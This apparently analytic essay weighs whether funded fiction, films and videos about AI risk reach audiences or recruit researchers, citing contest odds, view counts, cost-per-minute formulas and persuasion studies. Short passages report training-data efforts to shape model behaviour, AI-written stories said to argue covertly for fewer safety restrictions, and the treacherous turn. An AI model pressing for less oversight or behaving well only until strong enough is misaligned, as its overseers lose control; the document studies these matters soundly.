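Gertler's earlier answer to the writers implies a different reply. He considered lively discussion on the Forum one of the goals, so a story that only members read still served part of its purpose. That is a fair defence of the 2021 contest as a community event, but it doesn't help a funder who wants to recruit people from outside.

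FLI's 2025 rules partly addressed distribution by letting entrants submit a plan describing their audience, where they would publish and how those people would hear about the work. Keep The Future Human warned entrants that a broad audience is much harder to reach than a specific one. Prize-winners with strong plans could receive about $500 more to carry them out. The grand prizes were $10,000, so FLI offered about 20 times as much for making a piece as for getting it to an audience.

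### The odds of a hit

Nobody has counted how often such stories spread widely, but assume the figure is one in 10,000. The chance that at least one of *n* stories spreads is then 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ. The contests from 2021 to 2024, including FLI's worldbuilding contest, drew at least 390 or so entries. Rounding to 400 gives about a 4% chance that they include such a story. Adding FLI's 300 entries from 2025 raises it to about 7%.

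| Assumed share of stories that spread widely | Chance of at least one in 400 entries | Chance of at least one in 700 entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 33% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4% | 7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4% | 0.7% |

Even these figures overstate the contests' chances, because a story has to be published before it can spread. FLI displayed 13 of its 180 or so entries in 2024. Entrants could publish the rest themselves, but if none did, and the judges were no better than chance at picking stories that spread, the chance of a story from that contest spreading falls from 1.8% to about 0.1%.

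We therefore learn almost nothing about commissioning by comparing HPMOR with a typical prize story. A fair comparison would be with the best of many thousands of commissioned stories, but that many haven't been written yet.

The lack of a hit so far is also weak evidence. Suppose a prize makes a story five times as likely to spread, raising the chance from one in 10,000 to one in 2,000. There would still be an 82% chance of no hit among 400 entries, compared with 96% if prizes make no difference. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely before the contests should now put the chance that prizes make no difference at only 54%.

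The same arithmetic is discouraging for anyone who runs contests in the hope of a hit. If one story in 10,000 is a hit, a funder would need about 6,900 entries for an even chance of getting one. The AI Fables prizes came to about $80 per entry and FLI's 2024 prizes to about $390, so the prizes would cost between $570,000 and $2.7 million. A donor who believes Scott Alexander's claim that HPMOR brought in billions of dollars' worth of labour might still take that bet, which would depend on finding thousands more writers as good as those who have already entered.

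Wagner advises funders to adapt stories that have already spread, so they pay only after seeing which ones succeed. But a story's popularity among effective altruists doesn't show that its adaptation will appeal to outsiders.

### Five thousand novels for AI models

*ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), published on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, announced $5,000 towards Aaron Silverbook's plan to produce about 5,000 novels in which AI turns out well. The novels were intended as training text for AI models, not for human readers. Some critics worry that stories about treacherous machines will teach future models to behave like them. They call this hyperstition, a term from the philosopher Nick Land and his circle for a fiction that makes itself true. Alexander had helped write a sceptical blog post about the idea, which ended by jokingly asking whether a few thousand books about well-behaved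 AI would then solve alignment.

In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, Silverbook roughly estimated how much new fiction it would take for stories about good AI to outweigh stories about bad AI in a training set. He guessed that a training set has about a trillion words, of which perhaps a billion are fiction about AI. If the AI misbehaves in 70% of that fiction, there are 700 million words of bad AI and 300 million of good. A model can write a 100,000-word book for a few dollars, so doubling the good fiction would take 3,000 books and about $7,000. Adding 5,000 books would bring the good fiction to 800 million words, more than the bad, while adding only 0.05% to the whole training set. He thought any alignment plan that depends on the internet being nice was already doomed, but that adding the stories was worth a try.

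The novels retell old plots with a helpful AI added. In *Silicon Morality Plays*, Silverbook gave the example of *Huckleberry Finn* with a friendly AI companion who doesn't turn evil. He borrowed plots because models are bad at ending a story at the right point. Readers of Alexander's blog sent in about 200 ideas, but most gave the models too little structure.

Silverbook's *Special Persona Training* describes his next collection, 40,000 stories of about 10,000 words each about angelic beings who are always good to humanity. A group called Geodesic tested whether a model trained on the stories would behave better when told that it was one of these beings, and the results were mildly positive. But the stories seemed to work less well than dense, repetitive text stating that the beings are always good, and Silverbook became more pessimistic about using fiction to shape a model's character.

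*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that such text matters. It trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on different amounts of writing about AI. Adding artificial documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and adding documents about badly behaved AI made the scores noticeably worse. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. The experiment supports the worry about what models are trained on, but it does not show that a story works better than a plain description.

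Shallow Review's *Hyperstition studies* names Tice's colleague Kyle O'Brien and Alex Turner among the people working on this question, and puts the total effort at one to ten full-time researchers. Turner, whom Max Harms counts among HPMOR's recruits, proposed the idea behind the angel stories.

### The Unslop contest

Hyperstition, Silverbook's project, held its 2026 Unslop contest to get better fiction out of AI models. The contest did not aim to warn anyone about AI or to recruit researchers. The organisers said AI fiction "sucks" and asked entrants to build systems that could write a good short story of under 10,000 words with no human editing. *Machining Friction* (Horst, 2026) describes the selection from an entrant's point of view. Applicants first had to explain what was wrong with AI fiction and how they would fix it. The organisers cut a hundred people in the first round and more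 in the second, then bought each remaining entrant a subscription to an AI model. Horst, who teaches a university course on new media and AI, planned to feed her model research on AI and her own essays. *'Unslop AI fiction contest' directory*, an archive on Gwern's website, lists her story among the semi-finalists.

The literary blog Common Reader, in *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest* (2026), called the results "not slop" but not especially good either, and added that the same is true of much human fiction. Gwern, one of the judges, said he did not regret the time he spent on the best entries. He was more struck that many of the stories were, he argued, hidden allegories about chatbots, and that several implied AI systems should have more autonomy and fewer safety restrictions. Most of the judges had not noticed this as they read.

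Hacker News readers disagreed about the claim in the discussion of *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results* (2026). One had just read *The Tallyman*, which Gwern had named as a clear case, and found no such message in it. This reader said Senator McCarthy would have found communism in half the stories. Gwern replied that the story's monster is a debt collector with a clerk's polite voice who seems to regret what its rules force it to do. Another reader accepted that the monster stood for an AI but saw no argument that anyone should loosen its rules.

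If Gwern is right, a funder who has models write stories about friendly AI could pay for a message that nobody intended. Checking for one would be difficult, since Silverbook's 5,000 novels, at 100,000 words each, would take one person about sixteen years to read full-time.

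## Funded films, videos and scenarios: how many people they reached

Donors have also paid directly for films and videos about AI risk, and these have had far larger audiences than the prize-winning short stories. FLI's interviews with its worldbuilding winners had at most a few hundred public plays each on Zencastr, while the productions below had hundreds of thousands or millions of views.

| Production | Year | Who paid | Cost | Views |
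|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Slaughterbots* | 2017 | FLI | Unknown | Over 70 million by 2021, by FLI's count |
| Rational Animations, a YouTube channel | From 2021 | Open Philanthropy, FTX Future Fund, others | $4.4 million | Roughly 22 million by September 2025 |
| *Writing Doom* | 2024 | FLI, through a prize | Under $20,000, plus the director's time | 507,000 by September 2025 |
| *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, the *AI 2027* video | 2025 | 80,000 Hours | About $160,000 | 8.9 million by December 2025 |

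Many of these figures come from the makers. Others come from Abramovitch and Chen's *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), which estimates how much attention AI safety channels get per dollar, and from the discussion beneath it. None of the makers appears to have published how many viewers went on to take a course, ask about a job or apply for training.

### *Slaughterbots*

The film opens with a product launch, which Crowder (2017) described in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The head of a company called StratoEnergetics demonstrates a tiny drone with face recognition and an explosive charge, which blows open a mannequin's skull. Later in the eight-minute film, swarms of these drones assassinate political opponents. The main person behind the film was Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who wrote *Human Compatible*, the book Samin sent to olympiad winners.

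Russell and FLI wanted governments to ban weapons that choose and kill people without human intervention. They released the film in November 2017 and showed it that month at a UN meeting on conventional weapons in Geneva. *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute* (2017), from Russell's research centre CHAI, reported that major newspapers such as The Guardian covered the film and that national security think tanks discussed it. Diplomats and journalists were the right audience for this aim. Better alignment research would not stop a government from building such weapons, so there was little reason to expect the film to recruit alignment researchers.

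The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released a sequel, *if human: kill()*, on 30 November 2021, shortly before the UN conference that reviewed the weapons convention. According to FLI's press release, *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI* (2021), the first film had over 70 million views. FLI's *Special Newsletter Slaughterbots Sequel* (2021) included interviews about the film's policy goals and a link to a campaign website. The conference did not agree to a ban, but no film would have changed the reasons that governments with military programmes had to resist one.

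FLI's figure of 70 million is hard to check. Michaël Trazzi, who makes documentaries and short videos about AI safety, looked at FLI's YouTube channel in 2025 and found about 17 million total views. Three videos, about slaughterbots and nuclear war, accounted for some 12 million of them. If FLI's figure is right, at least 58 million of the film's views came from other channels and social networks. Some of those networks count a view after a few seconds.

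### *Writing Doom*

Suzy Shepherd made *Writing Doom* for the Future of Life Institute's 2024 contest, in which entrants had to explain superintelligence and its dangers. In the 27-minute film, the writers of a television series have to make an artificial superintelligence the villain of their next season. A newcomer with a background in machine learning explains how it might behave, and his colleagues object. Shepherd told the institute's podcast that she set the film in one room because she had little time after hearing about the contest. She gave the characters different ages and attitudes so that viewers would hear their own doubts from someone they could relate to.

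Shepherd learned a lot about AI risk from writing the script. She had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2018 and had friends in AI safety, but when one of her characters suggested turning the machine off, she couldn't say why that wouldn't work. She read up on it, and did the same whenever a character raised an objection she couldn't answer. About a week before filming, a second adviser told her she had left out the main point, the treacherous turn, in which an AI could behave well until it was strong enough to stop doing so. Shepherd added it. Like FLI's 2025 entrants, she learned by entering, but she already belonged to the circle that FLI hoped to expand.

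By September 2025 the film had 507,000 views. William Kiely, a commenter on the cost-effectiveness estimate, assumed that the average viewer watched a third of its 27 minutes. That gives about 4.56 million minutes of viewing, or 228 minutes per dollar of the $20,000 prize. Trazzi believed that Shepherd had spent less than the prize, but counting her own time would raise the cost. Kiely did not expect the film to create researchers, but he thought it had helped widen the range of opinions about AI that people treat as reasonable.

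Shepherd was uneasy about fiction with a message. It felt like propaganda to her because she knew she could have made an equally good film in which AI risk was unimportant. Companies that build AI can commission films too. In *A short film program to explore AI on screen*, Google announced support for short films about "the ways we want to coexist with this technology". If films do change minds, these companies may outspend safety donors.

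### Rational Animations

Rational Animations makes animated videos from essays and existing stories, such as Yudkowsky's "That Alien Message". This is close to Wagner's advice to start with writing that people already like. The approach is also expensive. Open Philanthropy first supported the channel in November 2021, gave it $1 million in May 2023, and made a larger grant in 2024.

Sources disagree on the size of the 2024 grant to Rational Animations. Open Philanthropy's *Rational Animations Video Animation Costs* lists €2.74 million over two years, or about $2.98 million. *Rational Animations* (2024), from Good Ventures, the foundation that funds much of Open Philanthropy's giving, lists exactly half that, €1.37 million. Abramovitch first counted $2.785 million in total from Open Philanthropy, which he could only have reached with the smaller figure. He added $400,000 from the FTX Future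 Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, and about 10% for other donors, making roughly $3.5 million. The channel then told him that its grants had come to $4,395,132, about a quarter more than his estimate.

Abramovitch said the channel spent more than all the others on his list combined. It had the most views, but another commenter, Michael Dickens, calculated that it got only about five per dollar, which implies about 22 million views. The grants also covered videos on rationality, effective altruism and technology in general, so only part of the money went to videos about AI, and less to stories about it.

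### When a forecast is fiction

The AI Futures Project presented *AI 2027* as a forecast and wrote it without a prize or outside commission, but it has much in common with fiction. An invented company, OpenBrain, builds increasingly capable AI agents while its rivals in China try to catch up, and the story splits into two endings, one in which humanity loses control. The forecasters did not claim to know what would happen in a particular month, so most of the events are made up. Entrants in FLI's worldbuilding contest did something similar in their year-by-year timelines to 2045.

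Unlike a fiction writer, a forecaster has to defend the plot. Mako Yass could give everyone Bright Moss without arguing that such a medicine was likely, but critics of *AI 2027* can challenge its dates and the assumptions behind them, and can eventually compare them with what happened. The story form makes it harder to remember that the plot is a forecast. Each added detail makes the scenario easier to picture but less probable, because every part has to come true. A reader may therefore find a scenario more convincing than its summary, even though the summary is more likely to be true.

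*AI 2027* counts as commissioned fiction only in a loose sense, because donors supported a non-profit that chose to present its forecast as a story. The video made from it is a clearer case, because the careers charity 80,000 Hours paid a crew and its own staff to dramatise the scenario for its new YouTube channel, AI in Context.

### The *AI 2027* video

80,000 Hours' *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025) recommended the video to people considering a career in reducing AI risk and said the wider public should join the discussion too.

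*Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025) reported that the team had expected the video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. By December 2025 it had 8.9 million views, averaging about nine and a half minutes each, for a total of about 1.4 million hours. Direct costs were about $50,000. Including staff time, the video cost about $160,000, or 11 cents per hour of viewing.

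The channel's second video told the true story of how Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, came to call itself "MechaHitler". It cost slightly more, $174,000, and by December had 2.7 million views and 419,000 hours of viewing. People shared the fictional scenario more widely, and 4% of its traffic came from outside YouTube, against 1.1% for the true story. But viewers watched a larger share of the true story on average, 35% against 29%, and were more likely to click on it when YouTube offered it. With only two videos, one of them three months older, this comparison can't show whether fiction does better than fact.

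Part of the video's success probably came from the scenario itself. Messinger noted that a BBC video about *AI 2027* was unusually successful and that a film on the subject by another YouTuber drew 8.1 times that YouTuber's normal audience. Messinger thought storytelling helped keep people watching, but so did the professional lighting, the repeated testing of titles and thumbnails, and the presenter, Aric Floyd, who used to act. A commenter on Messinger and Floyd's post launching the channel, *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, had already read *AI 2027* but found the video more moving.

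The critic Matt Reardon complained that the video didn't make an argument. The team later also felt that it had not been stating its central message directly, and used its third video to lay out the whole case for worrying about AI. By then the *AI 2027* video had passed 10 million views.

Messinger said she had no good data on who was watching or whether the video changed what they did. She wanted viewers to act but wasn't sure what to ask of them. A commenter who works on evaluating animal charities asked what the team was trying to achieve, and said that many animal welfare groups make documentaries without clear evidence that these are a cost-effective way to help animals. Messinger answered that the team had not yet settled on a final measure of success.

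She thought an hour of viewing could reasonably be valued at anywhere from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. At 11 cents per hour of viewing, the equivalent of an hour's reading cost between 33 cents and $33. Even $33 was towards the cheap end of the charity's other programmes. The hundredfold range comes entirely from uncertainty about the audience and its attention, since the number of hours is known fairly well.

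### A formula for attention

Abramovitch and Chen wanted donors to be able to compare such projects as they already compare health charities. Both had a stake in the results, since Chen runs Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, and Abramovitch recommends grants there. Chen introduced their *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* on Manifund's site, writing that AI safety videos had been among the platform's most popular projects and that it might support more of them. But they published their spreadsheet so that readers could put in their own values.

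They measured what they called quality-adjusted viewer minutes:

views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The first three terms give the time that people spent watching. Where a channel sent no figures, Abramovitch assumed that viewers watched 33% of each video. The other three terms are his judgements:

- **Qa, the audience:** A person chosen at random from the whole world counts as 1. Someone with more influence, or at a turning point in their career, counts for more, and an audience consisting only of the US president might count as a billion.
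- **Qf, how well the video conveys its message:** The standard is an average minute from Robert Miles, a YouTuber who explains AI safety. If a viewer would have to watch two minutes of another video to get as much out of it, that video scores 0.5.
- **Qm, the message itself:** This runs from −1 to 1, according to how close the message is to the one the evaluator most wants people to hear.

They then divided the total by the cost in dollars, counting unpaid work at the creator's market rate and subtracting income from advertising and sponsors.

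Good channels produced about 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying people the world's average wage of about $6 an hour to watch videos would buy ten minutes per dollar. A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement in 2025 cost $8 million and reached 120 million Americans, which is about eight minutes per dollar. These comparisons favour the channels somewhat, because the adjustment can multiply a minute by an audience weight of 4 or 12, and the other two figures are unadjusted.

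Such figures also helped make the case for one of Chen's own plans. When he introduced the estimate, he mentioned that Manifund might run a fellowship for content creators, hosted in person by Mox. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* cited about 120 viewer minutes per dollar to support its proposal to pay twenty people to make AI safety content full-time for three months. It called this a chance for "attention arbitrage", or buying attention where it is cheap.

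### Robert Miles's channel, step by step

Abramovitch estimated that people had watched Miles's channel for 31.6 million minutes. He assumed that Miles's work had cost $100,000 a year for ten years, or $1 million, which gives 31.6 minutes per dollar. He gave the audience a weight of 12, and the other two weights were apparently 1, so the result was about 379 adjusted minutes per dollar.

Miles then checked his own records and found that his channel had 46.4 million minutes of viewing. His appearances on Computerphile, a popular computer science channel, added an estimated 97.3 million. He could find only about $300,000 in grants. The table shows how much each change affects the result.

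| Figures used | Viewer minutes | Cost | Total weight | Adjusted minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abramovitch's first estimate | 31.6 million | $1 million | 12 | 379 |
| Miles's own viewing data | 46.4 million | $1 million | 12 | 557 |
| Adding Computerphile | 143.7 million | $1 million | 12 | 1,724 |
| Counting only grants as the cost | 143.7 million | $300,000 | 12 | 5,747 |
| First estimate with a weight of 4 | 31.6 million | $1 million | 4 | 126 |

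Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include income Miles had given up, for example while he paid for the work himself. The $300,000 is more useful to a donor deciding where to give, though the relevant amount may be lower because, according to another commenter, Miles used some of it for other projects. The larger figure is more useful for comparing ways talented people could spend their time. Computerphile is a harder case, because another team built that audience and presumably paid most of the costs.

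The last row uses the weight that Abramovitch gave Rational Animations' audience. The highest result is 45 times the lowest, even though both are for the same person making the same videos.

### Objections and replies

Several commenters doubted that minutes watched were the right measure. Jeff Kaufman would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than four million watch for an hour, although the second group would watch more minutes in total. Dickens suspected that the hundredth minute matters far less to a viewer than the first. He ranked the channels by views per dollar, and Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, compared with 36 for AI in Context, 7 for Miles and 5 for Rational Animations.

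Abramovitch asked when anyone had acted because of a video lasting less than a minute. He thought the value of a video or book rose almost in proportion to the time people spent on it, and he planned to give books extra weight because reading takes more effort. HPMOR does well on that reasoning. Reading all of it takes about 44 hours, as long as 280 average views of the *AI 2027* video. The video's 1.4 million hours of viewing equal about 32,000 complete readings of the novel. If 100,000 of the hundreds of thousands of people Scott Alexander mentions finished it, people have spent three times as long reading HPMOR as watching the video, which has 8.9 million views.

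The weights caused the sharpest argument. Trazzi objected that Abramovitch had given his long YouTube videos a total weight of 0.2 and his TikTok clips 0.1, against 12 for Miles, even though one of Trazzi's most popular videos was an interview with Miles. His own estimates were 2.7 and 1. He also said that Abramovitch had his viewing figures wrong by a factor of ten, and that correcting them and the cost raised the TikTok result from 18 to 389 adjusted minutes per dollar. Trazzi put the cost at $8,000, for the four weeks under his grant, but Abramovitch stood by $26,000, for 13 weeks of work. Using $26,000 would lower Trazzi's corrected result to about 120.

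Neel Nanda, whom Max Harms counts among HPMOR's recruits, agreed that a score of 0.2 was unfair to the YouTube videos. But he doubted that people scrolling through TikTok took in much, and he persuaded Trazzi to halve one of Trazzi's own scores.

The calculation accounted for recruitment only through the audience weight. Abramovitch had asked about 50 people which AI safety video-makers they watched, and they all named Miles first. Three told him they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos, so he raised the weight for Miles's audience. Trazzi replied that Miles comes to mind first because he was the earliest and shows his face. Like Rose's survey, the sample leaves out people who lost interest. Still, three people credit a video-maker with their careers, while nobody is known to credit a commissioned story.

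A commenter called lilly compared counting viewer minutes with counting the mosquito nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases they prevent. Viewer minutes matter only if they lead to something else. Jamie Harris raised the problem of survivorship bias, since Abramovitch had measured channels that were still going, and a donor deciding whether to fund video in general would also need to count the attempts that had collapsed or never found an audience. The same problem applies to the films in this section, which people know about because they succeeded.

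Abramovitch's estimate listed the FLI podcast with 17 million views at a cost of $500,000. According to Trazzi, the podcast had only about a million of those views, and most of the rest came from the films about slaughterbots and nuclear war, whose budgets the $500,000 probably left out. Abramovitch acknowledged that he had used figures for the whole channel and was waiting for FLI to send better ones. Until it does, the estimate can't show whether *Slaughterbots* was good value.

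### Who watches

The *AI 2027* video's first viewers included many people who already knew 80,000 Hours, because the charity announced it to a newsletter with 500,000 subscribers. As YouTube showed it to other people, a larger share of them clicked on it. Dickens suggested estimating a video's new viewers by subtracting the channel's usual views from the video's total. If a channel normally gets 10,000 views and one video gets 100,000, the extra 90,000 count as new. AI in Context had almost no earlier audience, so nearly all its viewers were new to the channel, though some would have heard of *AI 2027* or the dangers of AI elsewhere.

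About 197,000 people subscribed after watching, or one for every 45 views. They will probably see later videos, but subscribing takes one click and doesn't show whether someone is a computing student or a retired accountant. Messinger said in the discussion of Abramovitch's estimate that the team was first testing whether it could make good videos and would think about reaching the right audience later. *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi*, the team's post about the second video, again described reaching the right audience as future work.

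Trazzi published some demographics for his TikTok viewers. About a third were in the United States, 88% were over 25 and 61% were over 35. The median age at first contact in Rose's survey was 20, so most of Trazzi's viewers are well past the age at which those respondents started, and many must have careers they would be reluctant to leave. They can all vote, though, and some may work in government or the media.

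His most popular clip had 1.4 million views. About 217,000 people watched it to the end and about 11,000 followed the account, fewer than one viewer in 100. Drew Spartz, who runs another AI channel, suggested using advertising prices to measure influence. Advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less per view for short videos than for long ones, presumably because viewers of short videos are less likely to buy anything. A student deciding whether to apply for a doctorate may be similarly hard to reach in 30 seconds.

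### Why a million views can mean nothing, or a great deal

To estimate how many researchers a video recruits, a funder needs to know how many viewers could do the research, how many of those would not otherwise have entered the field, and how many of that group change course because of it. None of the four productions in this section has published any of these numbers. The figures below are invented and count each view as a different person.

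| For one million views | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers who could become researchers | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| Of those, people who would not enter the field anyway | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| Of those, people who enter because of the video | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 400 |
| New researchers | 0.01 | 2.5 | 100 |

The high case produces 10,000 times as many researchers as the low case from the same number of views. Knowing that the *AI 2027* video had 8.9 million views rather than one million would barely narrow that range.

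HPMOR's readers were probably closer to the right-hand column in the first row, because so many of them studied mathematics or computing. But many might have found AI safety anyway, which lowers the value in the second row. People who watch a film about superintelligence because YouTube recommends it are less likely to have the aptitude, but also less likely to have found the field without it. Messinger says most of her viewers would not have found 80,000 Hours by themselves.

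The third row also depends on what viewers can do next. Yudkowsky's readers could go to a CFAR workshop, and the *AI 2027* video ends with links to 80,000 Hours, which offers career advice. *Slaughterbots* directed viewers to a campaign, and *Writing Doom* directed them mainly to the ideas in the film. The *AI 2027* video is therefore the most likely of the four to produce researchers, though it is too early to look for them.

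### Emails to politicians

A large audience is more obviously useful for politics than for recruiting researchers. Almost every viewer in a democracy can write to a representative in minutes, whereas becoming a researcher takes years and a talent that few people have. Politicians also notice numbers, so a thousand mildly worried voters may influence a legislator, but mildly interested viewers will not produce any alignment results unless at least one of them becomes much more interested.

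The best evidence on whether AI safety videos lead viewers to act comes from counts of emails to their representatives. In May 2025 Siliconversations, a small channel that FLI has funded, published a video urging viewers to write to their representatives through a tool made by the campaign group ControlAI. Trazzi reported that about 80,000 views led to some 2,000 emails, a rate of 2.5%. Rational Animations also worked with ControlAI on a video, which got about 1.4 million views but led to many fewer emails, so its rate must have been below 0.15%. Trazzi's explanation was that Siliconversations spent its whole video asking people to send an email, while the Rational Animations video was about AI risk in general and left the request to a link.

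The larger video may have had other effects that nobody counted, and regular viewers of Siliconversations may have already wanted to write. But the comparison counts against judging a production by its views, because the video with about 18 times the audience produced less of the one action both videos asked for.

A production can also have political influence by reaching very few people. Messinger reported that someone who interviews influential figures had said *AI 2027* was the one thing that had got through to them. An official who read the scenario, or a diplomat who saw *Slaughterbots* in Geneva, would add one to the audience total, the same as anyone else. This is why Abramovitch allowed an audience weight as high as a billion. Advisers to governments seldom say which film or story they saw first, so a production could affect policy untraceably, and its makers could just as easily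 claim an effect it never had.

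## Experiments on what stories change in readers

The makers of the funded films counted viewers. Experimenters have measured how stories change people's opinions, mostly with stories about health, prejudice or climate change. Fiction's advocates go further and claim that a story can change what a president or a scientist does.

### The claim that fiction moves decisions

Max Harms made this claim in a 2025 essay, published on the day his novel *Red Heart* came out. His first example is Ronald Reagan, who in the summer of 1983 watched *War Games*, a film in which a teenage hacker breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a world war. Reagan ordered a security review, Harms writes, and was told that "the problem is much worse than you think". The first federal directives and laws against malicious hacking followed. Another example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who had read H. G. Wells's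 novel about atomic bombs and thought of it in 1933 when Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of nuclear power.

Harms gives several reasons to expect such effects. Readers argue less with a character than with an essayist, because they assume some characters will be wrong. A thriller can hold someone for 300 pages, while most people never read that much dry non-fiction at a stretch. He has met many laypeople who finished *AI 2027* but would not have got through a technical paper half as long. A novelist can also stipulate the answer to a disputed question, such as whether an AI wants power, and go straight to the consequences.

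A novelist who makes his living from self-published variations of *Pride and Prejudice* wrote a more cautious account for the Effective Altruism Forum. He thought a novel could change the world by influencing one important person or strengthening a mass movement, but that novels rarely convert opponents. *Uncle Tom's Cabin* made Northerners who already disliked slavery care more about ending it, which mattered because the North had enough voters to win the presidency. Slave owners mostly didn't read it, or called it dishonest.

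He argued that this limit matters less when the aim is for a few people to change their careers. A small group that cares intensely can do research or change a profession's norms without the broad, shallow agreement needed to win a vote. If he is right, a story that reaches only people who already half agree could still recruit some of them. He also warned that stories have least influence on subjects readers know at first hand, and that AI researchers saw every day how stupid their systems were, though the second point is much less true now.

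### Reagan and *War Games*

Harms's anecdote about Reagan can't by itself establish that the film caused the review or that anyone gave that reply. Even if every detail is right, the reply suggests that officials already knew about the problem. The film would then have sped up a reform that somebody was likely to propose anyway. Congress also had to pass the laws.

Reagan was also an unusual viewer because he had been a film actor. Harms points out that the president's missile defence programme resembled the plot of *Murder in the Air*, a 1940 film starring Reagan, though he allows that this may be a coincidence. He adds that *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war, hardened Reagan against nuclear weapons. Presidents watch many films, and people remember the ones that came just before a change of policy. A list of such cases therefore suffers from survivorship bias, as does a list of researchers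 who loved HPMOR.

Reagan's case is also a poor model for recruitment. The film only had to prompt him to ask a question, because he already had the power to order a review. A student who becomes curious about AI risk still needs years of training to become a researcher.

Fiction can also persuade people without teaching them something true. Currie, Ferguson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Fiction*, discuss *Fail Safe*, a 1964 film about an accidental American nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. They accept that an invented scenario can reveal a flaw in a real plan, but experts widely agree that the film got the actual procedures wrong. They also note that audiences may come to favor an opinion because they like the character who holds it.

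Harms agrees that fiction spreads errors as easily as truths. He once confidently told someone at a party that Disney didn't own Disney World, an idea he got from a science fiction novel. He also doubts that HPMOR did more than the Sequences to build the rationality community. He came to the field through Yudkowsky's technical work, and among the people who tell him how they got involved, neither HPMOR nor the Sequences is clearly the more common route.

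### What the experiments show on average

Researchers call this subject narrative persuasion. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) pooled studies that compared people exposed to a story with people who were not. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 77 experiments on film, television, radio and podcasts, with 24,380 participants. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Braddock and Dillard reported correlations (r), which convert to standard deviations with the formula 2r/√(1 − r²) if the two groups are the same size.

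| What changed | Braddock and Dillard | Rahmani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Attitudes | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Intentions | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Behaviour | 0.47 | 0.21 |

An effect of 0.28 would move the average person from the 50th to about the 61st percentile of people who hadn't seen the story, which is a modest change. The older figure for behaviour comes from only five studies with 978 participants, so the newer one is more reliable, although it too could plausibly be close to zero.

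Rahmani and colleagues left out printed stories, the kind the earliest AI-risk prizes paid for. The evidence for print is weaker. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* pooled 25 studies with 9,330 participants and reported a correlation of 0.063 between narratives and persuasion, or about 0.13 standard deviations. Audio and video stories had significant effects, but printed ones did not.

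The 2025 review also contains the closest thing to a test of commissioning. Rahmani and colleagues compared stories that researchers, charities or governments had designed to change their audiences with films and programmes made mainly to entertain. The two kinds changed people's minds about equally, with average effects of 0.233 for the designed stories and 0.241 for the entertainment.

The comparison may even be unfair to the commissioned stories. Researchers mostly tested these in the field, where the average effect was 0.11, and mostly tested entertainment in the laboratory, where it was 0.32. Nearly all the studies of prejudice, which stories seem especially good at reducing, also used entertainment. Both differences would make entertainment look more effective. But researchers who studied existing films and programmes chose which opinions to measure based on the story, so it isn't clear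 which kind of story had the easier test.

These experiments do not show whether people would have chosen to watch. Rahmani and colleagues suspect that the main advantage of stories is their ability to attract large and varied audiences, because the evidence that stories persuade better than plain information is weak. In 14 direct comparisons, stories were more persuasive by 0.23 standard deviations, but the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.13 to 0.60. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a review of health messages, found that statistics had more effect on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more effect on intentions. An effect on intentions would be useful for recruitment, which requires people to act.

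Effects measured at least a week after the story averaged 0.20, compared with 0.27 straight afterwards. Most studies took only one of these measurements, but almost all of those that followed the same people over time found a decline. Rahmani and colleagues also found few stories that changed people's values broadly. Viewers changed their minds about the issue in the story, such as vaccination. Becoming an AI safety researcher would usually take more than a change of mind about one issue.

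### Experiments with AI risk

Tabi Ward's honours thesis comes closest to testing AI-risk fiction. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Ward and her colleagues used ChatGPT to draft short stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had one version about a single victim and another that gave statistics. They showed one story to each of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, and measured their concern before and after.

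Readers' concern rose after every kind of story, and rose more when the story had a single victim. The difference was small (coefficient 0.06, standard error 0.03) and came almost entirely from readers finding the single-victim stories more vivid. The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by an AI. It was also the only one set in a hypothetical future, which suggests that stories about risks that haven't happened yet can be compelling.

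Ward's team has stronger evidence about which version worked better than about how much effect any story had. They describe no control group that read something unrelated and no later follow-up. People who answer the same questions twice within minutes may also guess what the researchers hope to see. The stories were about a page of controlled text, closer to the vignettes used in social psychology than to fiction people read for pleasure.

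Another experiment, with 1,200 Americans, did include a control group, but it tested emotional appeals, not stories. Fearful messages about extinction raised people's sense of the risk most, while hopeful ones led to more support for regulating AI. Both made people more likely to look for information about AI risk and to discuss it. Looking for information is the third of the six steps from a story to a research post, so this effect is closer to recruitment than a change of opinion is. The experiment also gives some support to FLI's preference in 2022 for hopeful worlds.

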